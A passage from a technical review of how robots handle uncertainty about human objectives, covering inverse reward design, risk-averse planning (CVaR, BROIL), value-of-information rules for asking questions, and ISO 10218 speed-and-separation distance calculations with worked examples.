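| Reward hacking | Two terrain sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | A reward fitted to the familiar terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
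| Classifier | The output of a classifier trained on grass, dirt and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the first two conditions, inverse reward design made the robot enter lava less often. No training map contained lava, so every possible weight on it fitted the evidence equally well. The robot stayed away because it planned for the worst of those weights. If positive and negative weights were equally likely, they would average to zero, and a robot that planned with the mean would have no reason to avoid lava.

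The conditions without a lava feature are closer to real robotics, because engineers don't build detectors for hazards they haven't thought of. With raw observations, the results were much like those in the first two conditions. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers, and reward functions that penalised those combinations were as likely as the one the engineer had written. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier assigned each lava cell to a familiar category before the robot evaluated it, and there was a fair chance that at least one cell was labelled as the target.

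These experiments are nine years old and involved no human engineers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the written rewards at random in the first two conditions and fixed them in advance in the others. The results show that the mechanism works when the robot's model of the engineer is roughly right.

### Worst cases for a whole route or for each step

A worst-case planner can choose one pessimistic reward function for a whole route, or a new one at every step. Suppose the desk also has a stack of papers on it, and the direct route passes over both the papers and the laptop. The robot considers two possible owners. One assigns a penalty of 5 to passing over the laptop and none to passing over the papers, and the other does the reverse. The direct route has a penalty of at most 5 with either owner. A planner that takes the worst case at each step adds the two penalties and gets 10, so it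 would prefer a detour with a penalty of 7. The total of 10 would be correct only for an owner who minds both, and the robot has ruled out that owner.

The step-by-step version nevertheless avoided lava much more reliably in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary tests. They suspect this was because the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. Step-by-step planning works if each hazard looks bad under at least one function in the sample, whereas planning for the whole route works only if a single function makes every hazard look bad. The extra pessimism may therefore have compensated for a poor approximation of the posterior.

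A second difficulty is that the worst case depends on what the robot compares each option with. In absolute cost, the arm's long route has the better worst case, at 1 against 5 for the short route. But if the robot scores each route by how much better or worse it is than the short one, the short route always scores zero. The long route scores +4 if the owner minds and −1 if they are indifferent. Its worst case is therefore −1, and a robot that chooses the option with the best worst case carries the mug over the laptop. A robot that maximises expected reward doesn't have this problem, because changing the zero point shifts the expected reward of every option equally.

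Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points. If the robot's starting state is used, the robot tends to stay where it is when its uncertainty is high. Using the average features from training makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. The training average worked best in Lavaland, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

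### Averaging the worst few per cent

Strict worst-case planning also ignores how probable the worst case is. The arm would take the long route even if the chance that the owner minds were one in a million. In practice, robots usually plan against a random sample from the posterior, so the sample size determines how cautious they are. If the probability that the owner minds is 0.024, a sample of ten has about a 22% chance of including an owner who minds, and a sample of 100 has about a 91% chance.

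Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes this choice explicit. It is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. At a probability of 0.024, the worst 5% of the arm's cases consist of 2.4 percentage points in which the short route's outcome is −5 and 2.6 points in which it is 0. The short route's CVaR is therefore −(0.024 × 5) ÷ 0.05, or −2.4. Value at risk, an older measure, gives only the outcome at the edge of the worst 5%, which is 0 here, so it does not reflect the possible harm.

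Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the ordinary average. Their method, BROIL, chooses the behaviour that maximises

λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. The short route has an expected reward of −0.12 and a CVaR of −2.4, and the long route scores −1 on both. The blend for the short route is −2.4 + 2.28λ, so the arm takes the long route when λ is below about 0.61 and the short one when it is above. Brown and colleagues showed that a computer can find the best behaviour by linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, if the problem has a limited number of states and the robot knows how its actions change them.

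One of the two experiments involved aging machines. The robot could replace a machine's parts at a known typical cost or leave them alone. Leaving them alone was cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. At λ = 1, the robot never replaced anything. At λ = 0, where it planned for the worst 1% of cases, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst cases.

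In the other experiment, the robot saw one demonstration, in which the demonstrator stayed on the white cells of a red and white grid. The robot then had to find its way from a corner that the demonstration hadn't covered. At λ = 1 it took a shortcut through the red cells. At λ = 0 its route again depended on the zero point. It avoided red altogether when it measured its reward relative to the demonstrator's, but still crossed one red cell when it measured absolute reward, since white cells might also have negative reward and the shortcut crossed fewer of them.

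BROIL did better than two older methods in this grid, but Brown and colleagues scored all three against the robot's own posterior, so the comparison assumes that the posterior is right. They say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

CVaR does not help if the robot applies it to a point estimate. After one short-route demonstration, the arm's best guess is "indifferent", and under that guess the short route carries no penalty even in the worst 5% of cases. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests a similar case, in which a robot plans from recorded data with few observations of a hazardous cell. A robot that maximised expected reward always drove into the hazard. One that optimised CVaR using a point estimate also did so until it had enough observations. Only a robot that kept a set of probability estimates consistent with the data stayed safe throughout. The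 uncertainty in this test was about how often the cell caused a crash, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about objectives.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR at each step, because it is hard to compute for a whole sequence of decisions. On two simulated problems in which the robot was unsure of the state of the world, the paper's planners reduced tail risk by 17% to 51%. However, when a planner considers the worst 10% of cases, the proven bound on its error grows roughly tenfold with each further step it looks ahead.

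### Caution after a few pushes

A robot can also use physical corrections to learn what it is unsure of. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes an arm that carries coffee near a laptop and a table. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and because the table is next to the laptop, the push also moves the arm away from the table. A robot using earlier methods would conclude that the user wants it to avoid both, but the user may be happy for the arm to cross the table.

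Losey and O'Malley use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. After each push, the robot updates its estimate of the weights:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

Earlier methods used a fixed learning rate in place of K. The filter calculates K from the robot's current uncertainty and the expected noise in the person's pushes, so a push changes the estimate more when the robot is unsure. It also keeps a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related.

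Once the user stops giving corrections, the robot builds a small set of candidate weights, including the current estimate and versions one standard deviation above and below it in each direction of uncertainty. The robot looks for the path whose worst case over this set is least bad. In the illustrations, a robot that was confident about the laptop but unsure about the table avoided the table.

This search is difficult for a real arm, so Losey and O'Malley simplified it. The robot finds the best achievable path for each candidate, selects the candidate whose best path scores lowest, and plans only for that one. This can produce a different plan from the full search. With the two possible owners from before, one who minds the laptop and one who minds the papers, suppose the arm can pass over either object or take a detour with a penalty of 1. The full worst-case search chooses the detour,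 but the simplified version picks one owner and chooses the route that owner likes, which the other owner minds.

In simulations, the filter learned users' preferences faster than the method with a fixed learning rate, even though the simulated users made biased corrections that violated the filter's assumptions. Losey and O'Malley illustrated the cautious planning with example paths but didn't measure how much harm it prevented or how large its drawbacks were.

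### What caution costs

Critics object that a robot this careful will be useless, and supporters of cautious planning partly agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured the reward lost to caution in a grid world where the robot learned its objective from a series of simulated answers. While the robot was unsure, its cautious routes earned much less reward than those of a planner that ignored risk. It often stayed near its starting point and ignored its goal, a problem known as "blindness to success". The loss disappeared abruptly once the robot was almost certain of the objective. This suggests that the loss is temporary for a robot that keeps learning,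 though it is permanent for the arm alone in the office.

A more recent result is worse for the supporters. *UBP2* (2026) describes robots that learn from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. During training the method seeks out uncertain behaviour in order to learn from it. In an additional test, the researchers reversed this at the end of training, so that the robot avoided whatever it was unsure of. On four simulated manipulation tasks the success rates fell as follows:

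| Task | Ordinary planning | Avoiding uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Second | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Third | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Fourth | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Three of the four cautious results have standard errors of 20 points or more, so the size of each loss is uncertain. The test measured only success, and the tasks may have contained no dangers to avoid. *UBP2* suggests that its uncertainty estimates were good for choosing what the robot should explore but poor for judging risk. If so, caution reduced the robot's success without making it any safer.

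Caution can also improve performance. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movement. In one task, a robot had to learn from three pairwise preferences to collect rubbish and avoid a grey border region. The preferences had several possible explanations, because the better demonstrations had also spent more time in the white area. A robot that planned for the mean of its posterior gave similar weight to collecting rubbish and being in the white area, and collected 1.6 pieces on average. The cautious robot used the same method of inference but couldn't rely on a reward for staying in the white area. It collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps in the border region, compared with 1.2 for the other robot.

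In a second task, a simulated arm had to reach a target past a region that no demonstration had covered. The cautious arm spent an average of 1.7 steps in that region, compared with 13.5 for the arm that used the average reward function, and the two spent similar amounts of time at the target. The reported results slightly overstate the method's advantage, because for the rubbish task Javed and colleagues reported the best of several values of λ, and a user wouldn't know in advance which value was best. Still, the results show that caution doesn't always reduce performance. It helped here because the average reward function was a bad description of what the demonstrator wanted.

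More caution isn't always safer. In another task tested by Javed and colleagues, a robot could cut through a region that was slightly beneficial on average but carried a 5% chance of a very large penalty. At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the robot did worse than at λ = 0.2 on both expected reward and CVaR. They attribute this to unstable training, since the robot was learning from only a few extreme cases.

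Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected reward. In Liampas's comparison, this rule worked better than worst-case planning when the multiplier was 1. A large multiplier can produce absurd results. With a multiplier of 100, the short route over the laptop scores −58.7, although its worst possible reward is −5. The arm would instead choose an action with a certain reward of −50. Liampas warns that such a robot might choose a harmful action just because its result was certain.

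Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain where this rule goes wrong. They study reward functions for language models, but their mathematics is general. They show that planning for the mean, for the worst case and with a variance penalty all come from one formula:

cautious reward = −τ × log E[exp(−reward ÷ τ)]

As τ grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. If the robot's belief is a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. The arm's belief about the laptop is very lopsided, so this mean-minus-variance approximation fails. At τ = 1, the exact formula gives the short route −1.51, worse than the long route's −1, while the approximation gives it −0.41, which is better. For beliefs with a long tail of bad outcomes, Hahami and colleagues suggest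 measures such as CVaR instead.

Cautious planning can make a robot perform worse than necessary by guarding against implausible worst cases. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) limit the worst cases to reward functions that have a chosen correlation r with the written reward, measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference robot. The planner then maximises, in effect, r times the written reward minus √(1 − r²) times a penalty for departing from the reference behaviour. These multipliers are 0.8 and 0.6 at r = 0.8, and 0.3 and about 0.95 at r = 0.3, so a robot with a less trustworthy written reward stays closer to the reference behaviour.

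In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalised departures from the reference behaviour under the written reward alone. It also had a higher average reward over a wide range of correlations, so making it more robust didn't have to worsen its ordinary performance. But Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only robots that never do anything the reference robot would never do. The correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward for any other action could be, so the robot would have to avoid all such actions, including beneficial ones.

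### Who sets the risk level

Each of these methods has at least one parameter that determines how much expected reward the robot gives up for safety, and its value can't be derived from the posterior. BROIL has two such parameters, and the table shows how they interact for the arm at a probability of 0.024.

| Worst cases considered | CVaR of the short route | The arm takes the short route if λ is above |
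|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5 | 0.82 |
| 5% | −2.4 | 0.61 |
| 10% | −1.2 | 0.19 |
| 20% | −0.6 | any value |

Two engineers who both set λ to 0.5 would build arms that behave differently if one considered the worst 5% of cases and the other the worst 10%. Brown and colleagues leave these settings to the user and argue that they should suit the application. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. Leaving the settings to the user is sensible when the user bears the consequences, but in the office, the person who configures the arm may not own the laptop.

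Hahami and colleagues propose a default for the level of caution: the coefficient that language model training methods already use to limit how far a model may move from its starting behaviour. They acknowledge that the coefficient and the level of caution have different purposes and needn't be equal. The default is convenient, but it doesn't depend on how bad an injury or a broken laptop would be.

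Robots could also adjust their own tolerance for risk. *DiffCVaR* (2026) aims to let robots do this as they avoid moving obstacles, because a fixed level makes them too conservative. The designer then has to decide what the robot should gain by taking more risk, so the judgement about acceptable harm becomes part of the training objective.

Learning the level of caution from people's own choices is complicated by how people weigh risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, note that people give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies, while most learning methods assume that they weigh outcomes in proportion to probability. In preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, with preferences generated by risk-sensitive users, a learner that modelled this tendency recovered much better reward functions than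 one that didn't. A robot that makes the usual assumption could mistake a person's caution about a small risk for a very strong dislike of the outcome, and if it then planned cautiously as well, it would count the same caution twice.

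## The case for asking when the answer is worth its cost

The arm that worked alone in the office could only plan around its uncertainty about the laptop. If the owner is at the desk, the arm can ask whether they mind, and a clear answer removes the need for caution. Supporters of this approach argue that a robot should reduce its uncertainty about what people want as well as allow for it. Because each question interrupts someone, they say the robot should ask only when it expects the answer to improve its decision enough to justify the interruption.

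### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the robot expects to do if it learns something before it acts. Write V(belief) for the expected reward of the best action the robot can choose, given what it believes. Then

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(current belief)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this formula to language-model agents that help people with tasks such as choosing flights. The agent works out the value of several candidate questions and asks the best one if it is worth more than a question costs. Otherwise it acts.

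In the mug example, let p be the probability that the owner minds, and suppose their answer would tell the arm for certain. The expected cost is 1 for the long route and 5p for the short one, and without asking, the arm takes the route where it is lower. After asking, it takes the long route if the owner minds and the short one otherwise, for an expected cost of p. The answer is therefore worth the smaller of 1 and 5p, minus p.

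When p is 0.5, the arm would take the long route at a cost of 1. An answer halves the expected cost, so it is worth 0.5. After one long-route demonstration, p is 0.785 and the answer is worth 0.215. After one short-route demonstration, p is 0.024 and the answer reduces the expected cost from 0.12 to 0.024, so it is worth 0.096. If a question costs 0.15, the arm asks when p is 0.5 or 0.785, but takes the short route without asking when p is 0.024.

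These values equal the arm's incentive to defer to a person who never errs, because the arm would learn the same thing from that person's decision to allow or stop the short route as from their answer.

The expected value of an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking, is never negative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that choose from the same set of actions before and after the answer. The expected reward of any one action is a straight-line function of the agent's belief, so the expected reward of the best action is a curve that bends upwards. The possible beliefs after the answer average out to the current belief, and the average height of such a curve is never below its height at the average point. The proof also shows that an answer is worth nothing to a robot that would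 do the same thing whatever the answer was.

### Why the spread is a poor trigger

Suppose the damage would cost 500 instead of 5, perhaps because the laptop holds the only copy of a manuscript, while the arm's belief stays at 0.024. (In practice, a short-route demonstration would be much stronger evidence of indifference with so much at stake, but fixing the belief keeps the comparison simple.) The entropy is still 0.16 bits because it depends only on the probabilities. But the short route's expected cost rises to 12, so without asking, the arm would take the long route at a cost of 1. With an answer, its expected cost falls to 0.024. The question is now worth 0.976, over four times as much as at a belief of 0.785, where the entropy was 0.75 bits.

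No entropy threshold gives the right decision for both laptops. If the threshold is below 0.16 bits, the arm asks about the ordinary laptop, although the answer is worth less than the question costs. If the threshold is higher, the arm doesn't ask about the laptop with the manuscript.

Asking about the manuscript saves the arm a detour that is unnecessary 97.6% of the time. It doesn't make the laptop safer, since the arm would have avoided the laptop anyway. Asking prevents damage only when the robot would otherwise have taken the risk. If the damage were a loss of 40, the short route would have an expected loss of 0.96 and the arm would take it. The question would then be worth 0.936, all of it from avoided damage. So when a robot has a safe fallback, asking mainly makes it more useful, and asking improves safety when the robot has no fallback or would not choose it.

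Dong and colleagues tested the effect of stakes with two guessing games. In one, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. They compared an agent that used the value rule with one that kept asking until it was 90% confident. In one pair of games, each question reduced the reward by 0.05. In the medical game, the confidence-threshold agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-rule agent asked thirteen and got the right one. In the animal game, the value-rule agent stopped after eight questions with the right animal, though it was only 55% confident. The confidence-threshold agent needed seventeen questions to reach the same answer.

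Across several tasks and question costs, the value rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. It did badly when the question cost was very high. At a cost of 0.20 in the guessing games, one of the two language models asked so many questions under the value rule that it would have done better never to ask.

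### Rules that robots use

Many systems still use entropy. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking assistant for people who say something vague, such as that they want a healthy breakfast, and then start fetching ingredients. A language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions and gives each one a score, which the robot turns into probabilities. The robot asks a question when

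entropy > C(t) × log(number of plausible dishes)

C(t), the cost of interrupting, is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from questioning the cook too often. The logarithm of the number of dishes is the highest possible entropy, so the rule sets a threshold on entropy as a share of its maximum. Ghose and colleagues describe this as weighing the information gained against the interruption, but the trigger uses the current entropy rather than the expected gain, which affects only the choice of question.

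In a simulation of 967 cooking sessions with 30 possible recipes, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per session. The dish it considered most probable was correct 57.5% of the time without questions and 75.2% with them, and its unnecessary steps fell from 4.90 to 4.10 per session. With questions and a larger language model, the figures were 78.9% and 3.12, but some of that improvement may come from the model. A real robot was tested in three sessions with people from the research group.

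An entropy trigger is reasonable in this kitchen because most wrong guesses waste about the same few steps. But the trigger has no term for harm, so it would give doubt about a nut allergy no more weight than doubt about the sauce.

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that lets a human expert choose the next move when the variance of its return exceeds a threshold. The return is the total reward the robot will collect from its current position onwards. During training, the agent learns to predict both the average return and the average squared return. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return.

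They tested this in simulated grids with traps and a slippery floor, where the agent's chosen move took effect only 45% of the time. The variance was highest beside the traps, so the agent called for help where a slip would do the most damage. This shows that variance responds to stakes. However, it measures the risk in what the robot is about to do, and a safe detour carries none. The table compares it with the two rules above, using the mug example.

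| Belief that the owner minds | Cost if they do | Entropy (bits) | Variance of the chosen route's return | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.785 | 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.215 |
| 0.024 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.096 |
| 0.024 | 500 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.976 |

If a question costs 0.15, every question is worth asking except the one at a belief of 0.024 and a cost of 5. A variance trigger would make the arm ask only that question. Singi and colleagues designed their rule for doubt about how moves turn out rather than what people want. Its behaviour here is defensible as a safety measure, because this is the only case in which the arm puts the laptop at risk. But an owner who never minded would have to watch the arm take detours indefinitely.

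Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, compare the value of asking with the value of acting. Their robot follows spoken instructions from people who also point, often inaccurately, at the object they mean. A vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text together, scores how well each object fits the words. A geometric model scores how well it fits the gesture. The robot combines the two scores into a belief and computes

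value of acting = P(most likely object) × reward for success

value of asking = the average value of acting after each answer − the cost of the question

The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about attributes such as colour, size or position. It asks the best one when doing so has a higher value than acting immediately.

In one scene with several bottles, the two leading candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot keeps only the most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, then rescales them, here to 0.57 and 0.43. If success is worth 1, acting at once is worth 0.57, and asking a question that separates the bottles is worth 1 minus its cost. The robot should therefore ask if the question costs less than 0.43, and it did ask. In another scene, it was confident that the person meant a toy under a table and fetched it without asking.

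Lu and colleagues gave a wheeled humanoid robot eight tasks, three times each. It planned correctly in 20 of 24 attempts (83.3%) when it could not ask questions and 22 of 24 (91.7%) when it could, so the evidence for asking is a difference of two attempts. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the robot asked. Combining words with gestures helped far more, since the success rate was below 46% with either alone.

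MIGU's calculation gives every mistake a value of zero, whether the robot picks up the wrong juice or a bottle of bleach. Its shortcut of dropping unlikely candidates would also be dangerous for the mug arm. With a belief of only 0.024 that the owner minds, the arm would discard that possibility before calculating anything, so raising the damage from 5 to 500 would not change its decision. A value rule protects against rare harms only if the designer includes them in the calculation.

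Other robots ask for help often enough to keep their error rate below a chosen limit, but this guarantee depends on the quality of their confidence scores.

### Fewer questions in a simulated kitchen

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of how often an agent asks and what it gains by asking. Their agent prepared breakfasts in a text-based simulation of a house with more than 230 objects. A language model played the user, who had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The agent kept a separate probability for each possible preference and asked all its questions before carrying out its plan. The table gives the results for users whose preferences the agent had not seen.

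| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Value rule | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Value rule, with profiles of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The value rule did about as well as always asking, while asking a tenth as many questions. It did better still when the agent could read other users' profiles, but the agent that always asked had no profiles, so that comparison gives the value rule an advantage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report a higher figure, 58.8%, for a test in which the profiles included the user's own.

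Even the agent that knew all the preferences satisfied only about two-thirds of them, which suggests that much of the remaining failure came from planning rather than uncertainty about the user. The users were also simulated, and each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. Real people might mind interruptions more and answer less clearly.

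### Choosing what to ask

A robot that has decided to ask still needs a question. Many systems choose the one with the largest information gain, which is the expected drop in entropy. Calculating it directly means working out a new belief for every possible answer, but there is an equivalent formula:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | objective)]

H stands for entropy. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be about what to say, averaged over the objectives they might have. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that the formula therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

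Suppose a robot arm thinks it equally likely that its owner does or doesn't mind it passing over a laptop. It asks the owner to choose between two routes that both pass over the laptop, one slightly further to the left. The owner has no reason to prefer either route, even if they mind, so they pick at random. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not the arm knows the objective, so the information gain is zero.

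The other pair consists of the long and short routes from the original example. The arm assigns probability 0.625 to the owner choosing the long route, which gives an entropy of 0.954 bits. If the owner minds, their choice is almost certain and has an entropy of 0.130 bits. If they are indifferent, it has an entropy of 0.840 bits. The average is 0.485, so the gain is 0.954 − 0.485, or 0.469 bits. An arm that chose the question with the least predictable answer would show the owner the two nearly identical routes.

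Like an entropy trigger, information gain doesn't measure whether an answer would help the robot do its task. Asking whether the penalty is 5 or 50 can gain a full bit without changing the arm's route. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which nothing is deducted for asking and the robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the person's true objective. That reward depends on how sure the robot is of the true objective, not on how well it does the task.

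One comparison tested the value rule against an agent that maximised information gain, using ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who had one particular meaning in mind. With a small language model, the value rule achieved its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The other agent asked up to 9 and stayed just below 0.54. The scores were close, so the value rule's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions.

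In another version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Acting therefore also provides information, which the value rule includes in the value of acting. The agent using this rule scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections in total, while the agent using information gain needed 6.9 to score 0.58. For a robot, this reasoning holds only if the person can undo the mistake or stop it in time. The owner can correct the arm while it is moving the mug towards the laptop, but once the coffee has spilled, it is too late.

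### Questions that pay off only in sequence

Most of the rules in these experiments are one-step rules, which value a question as if the robot will ask it and then act. This can make a useful question look worthless. Suppose the short route passes over a stack of papers as well as the laptop. The owner has a 0.5 probability of minding about each, independently, and each one they mind about adds 5 to the cost. Without asking, the arm takes the long route at a cost of 1. If it learns only that the owner doesn't mind about the laptop, the papers still give the short route an expected cost of 2.5, so it takes the long route anyway. Neither question alone can change its decision, so a one-step rule gives both a value of zero.

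But there is a one in four chance that the owner minds neither, in which case the arm could skip the whole detour. It can ask about the laptop first, and about the papers only if the first answer is favourable. At 0.15 per question, this plan costs 0.225 on average and saves 0.25. The one-step rule would never ask, even at 0.01 per question, when the plan would save 0.235 more than it cost.

A one-step rule also undervalues answers the robot can reuse. At a belief of 0.024, the answer about the ordinary laptop is worth 0.096 for one trip, which is less than 0.15. If the arm must make the trip twice and the owner's wishes stay the same, the answer is worth 0.192, which is more than 0.15, so asking is worthwhile.

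The remedy is to plan over beliefs. The robot treats what it knows as part of its situation and works backwards from the point where no further question would help. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, do this for drones on search-and-rescue missions. Their system first finds the possible routes and records which uncertain obstacles, such as smoke or a net, each route assumes to be passable. It then finds the cheapest way of asking until only one route remains:

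cost(belief) = minimum over sets of obstacles of [λ₁ + λ₂ × number of obstacles + expected cost(belief after the answers)]

Here λ₁ is the cost of interrupting the operator and λ₂ is the cost of checking each obstacle. The cost is zero once every remaining possibility leads to the same route. The drone never asks about an obstacle that can't affect its route.

In the experiments, Fang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1. With those weights, the arm should ask about the laptop and the papers together, for a penalty of 12. Asking about them separately would add a penalty of 11 for the first question and another 11 for the second, which the arm would need to ask half the time, for an average of 16.5.

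In 25 simulated scenarios, a drone that never asked questions succeeded in 71% of runs in the simple scenarios and 40% in the complex ones. A drone that asked about every uncertainty always succeeded. A drone that planned its questions also always succeeded, and it asked 56.8% fewer. In real flights with three spoken commands, the drone that never asked completed one of the three missions. The other two drones completed all three. The one that asked about everything averaged 2.7 questions, and the one that planned averaged 1.3.

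This shows that a robot can plan a series of questions and still ask few of them, but it only partly answers the objection. The planned questions were about obstacles, not the operator's objective. When the drone was unsure which box the operator meant, a language model listed the boxes above a probability threshold and the drone asked until one remained. The calculation also leaves out the option of acting while some doubt remains, so it would make the drone ask a question even if the routes differed by a few centimetres.

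The computation needed to plan over beliefs also grows quickly. Each yes-or-no unknown can be true, false or still open, so 4 unknowns give 81 possible states of knowledge and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step rule is short-sighted, but say that exact planning is intractable for agents that converse in ordinary language. Lu and colleagues limit their robot to one question so that it can respond in real time.

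An agent can also learn from experience to look further ahead. In one of Singi and colleagues' grids, a shortcut ran between traps. An agent that had practised with the expert during training took the shortcut because it had learned that it could get help there. The agent that relied on variance went the long way round and earned less. But the first agent had called the expert about 70,000 times in training, far more than any real person would answer.

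## The case for physical safety that does not depend on reading intentions

In the examples so far, the worst the arm could do was damage a laptop. If somebody's hand is in its path, a safety engineer will want more than a well-informed posterior over that person's objective. On this view, a robot can only ever guess what a person wants, and nobody can certify a guess, so the robot should be unable to injure people regardless of what they want.

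### Why a guess is hard to certify

A safety function can be certified only if someone other than its designer can check it. An inspector can measure how far away a person was when a robot began to brake and how long the robot took to stop. No comparable measurement can check a 0.024 probability that someone minds about a laptop, because the true objective is hidden and the figure depends heavily on the assumed rationality coefficient. Cautious planning has the same problem, because it takes its worst cases from the same posterior.

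Small error rates also add up. Suppose a robot correctly interprets 99.9% of a colleague's reaches, and the colleague reaches past it 500 times a shift. The robot will misread one reach about every two shifts.

Better inference could lower that number, but some dangerous movements don't follow from any objective. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, gives the example of a person involuntarily reaching into a robot's work area. Someone who trips and falls towards a robot arm doesn't intend to move that way, so even a robot that knew exactly what they wanted would fail to predict the fall. Supporters of intention modelling have no good answer to this, since more data about people's aims wouldn't help.

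### Keeping a distance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, and *Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, including the tool and the workpiece. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard's rules for people and robots working together to a 2016 technical specification, which the new edition absorbed.

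One of these rules, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stay far enough from people that it can always stop before touching them. The minimum distance is the sum of how far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot moves in that time, and allowances for imperfect sensing.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm. The person moves towards the arm at up to 0.8 metres per second, and the arm moves towards the person at up to 0.3 metres per second. The controller takes 0.08 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.15 seconds to stop. The following calculation assumes that the arm brakes evenly.

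| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 |
| Arm's movement while its controller reacts | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
| Arm's movement while it brakes | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 |
| How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | | 0.080 |
| Error in the measured positions of person and arm | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.040 |
| Total | | 0.35 |

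The arm must therefore begin to stop once the person is 35 centimetres away. The person's movement accounts for over half of this distance, and the formula assumes that they are heading straight for the arm at full speed, regardless of where they want to go.

An engineer can also turn the formula round and calculate how fast the robot may move at the current distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this version to limit a robot's speed:

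v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

Here S is the current distance, v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T is the reaction time, a is how quickly the robot can decelerate, and C is the allowance for sensing. For the arm above, a is 2 metres per second squared and C is 0.12 metres. The table gives the permitted speed in metres per second.

| Distance to the person | Person may approach at 1.6 m/s | Person may approach at 0.8 m/s | Person certain to stay still |
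|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 0.35 m | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 m | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| 1 m | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.72 |

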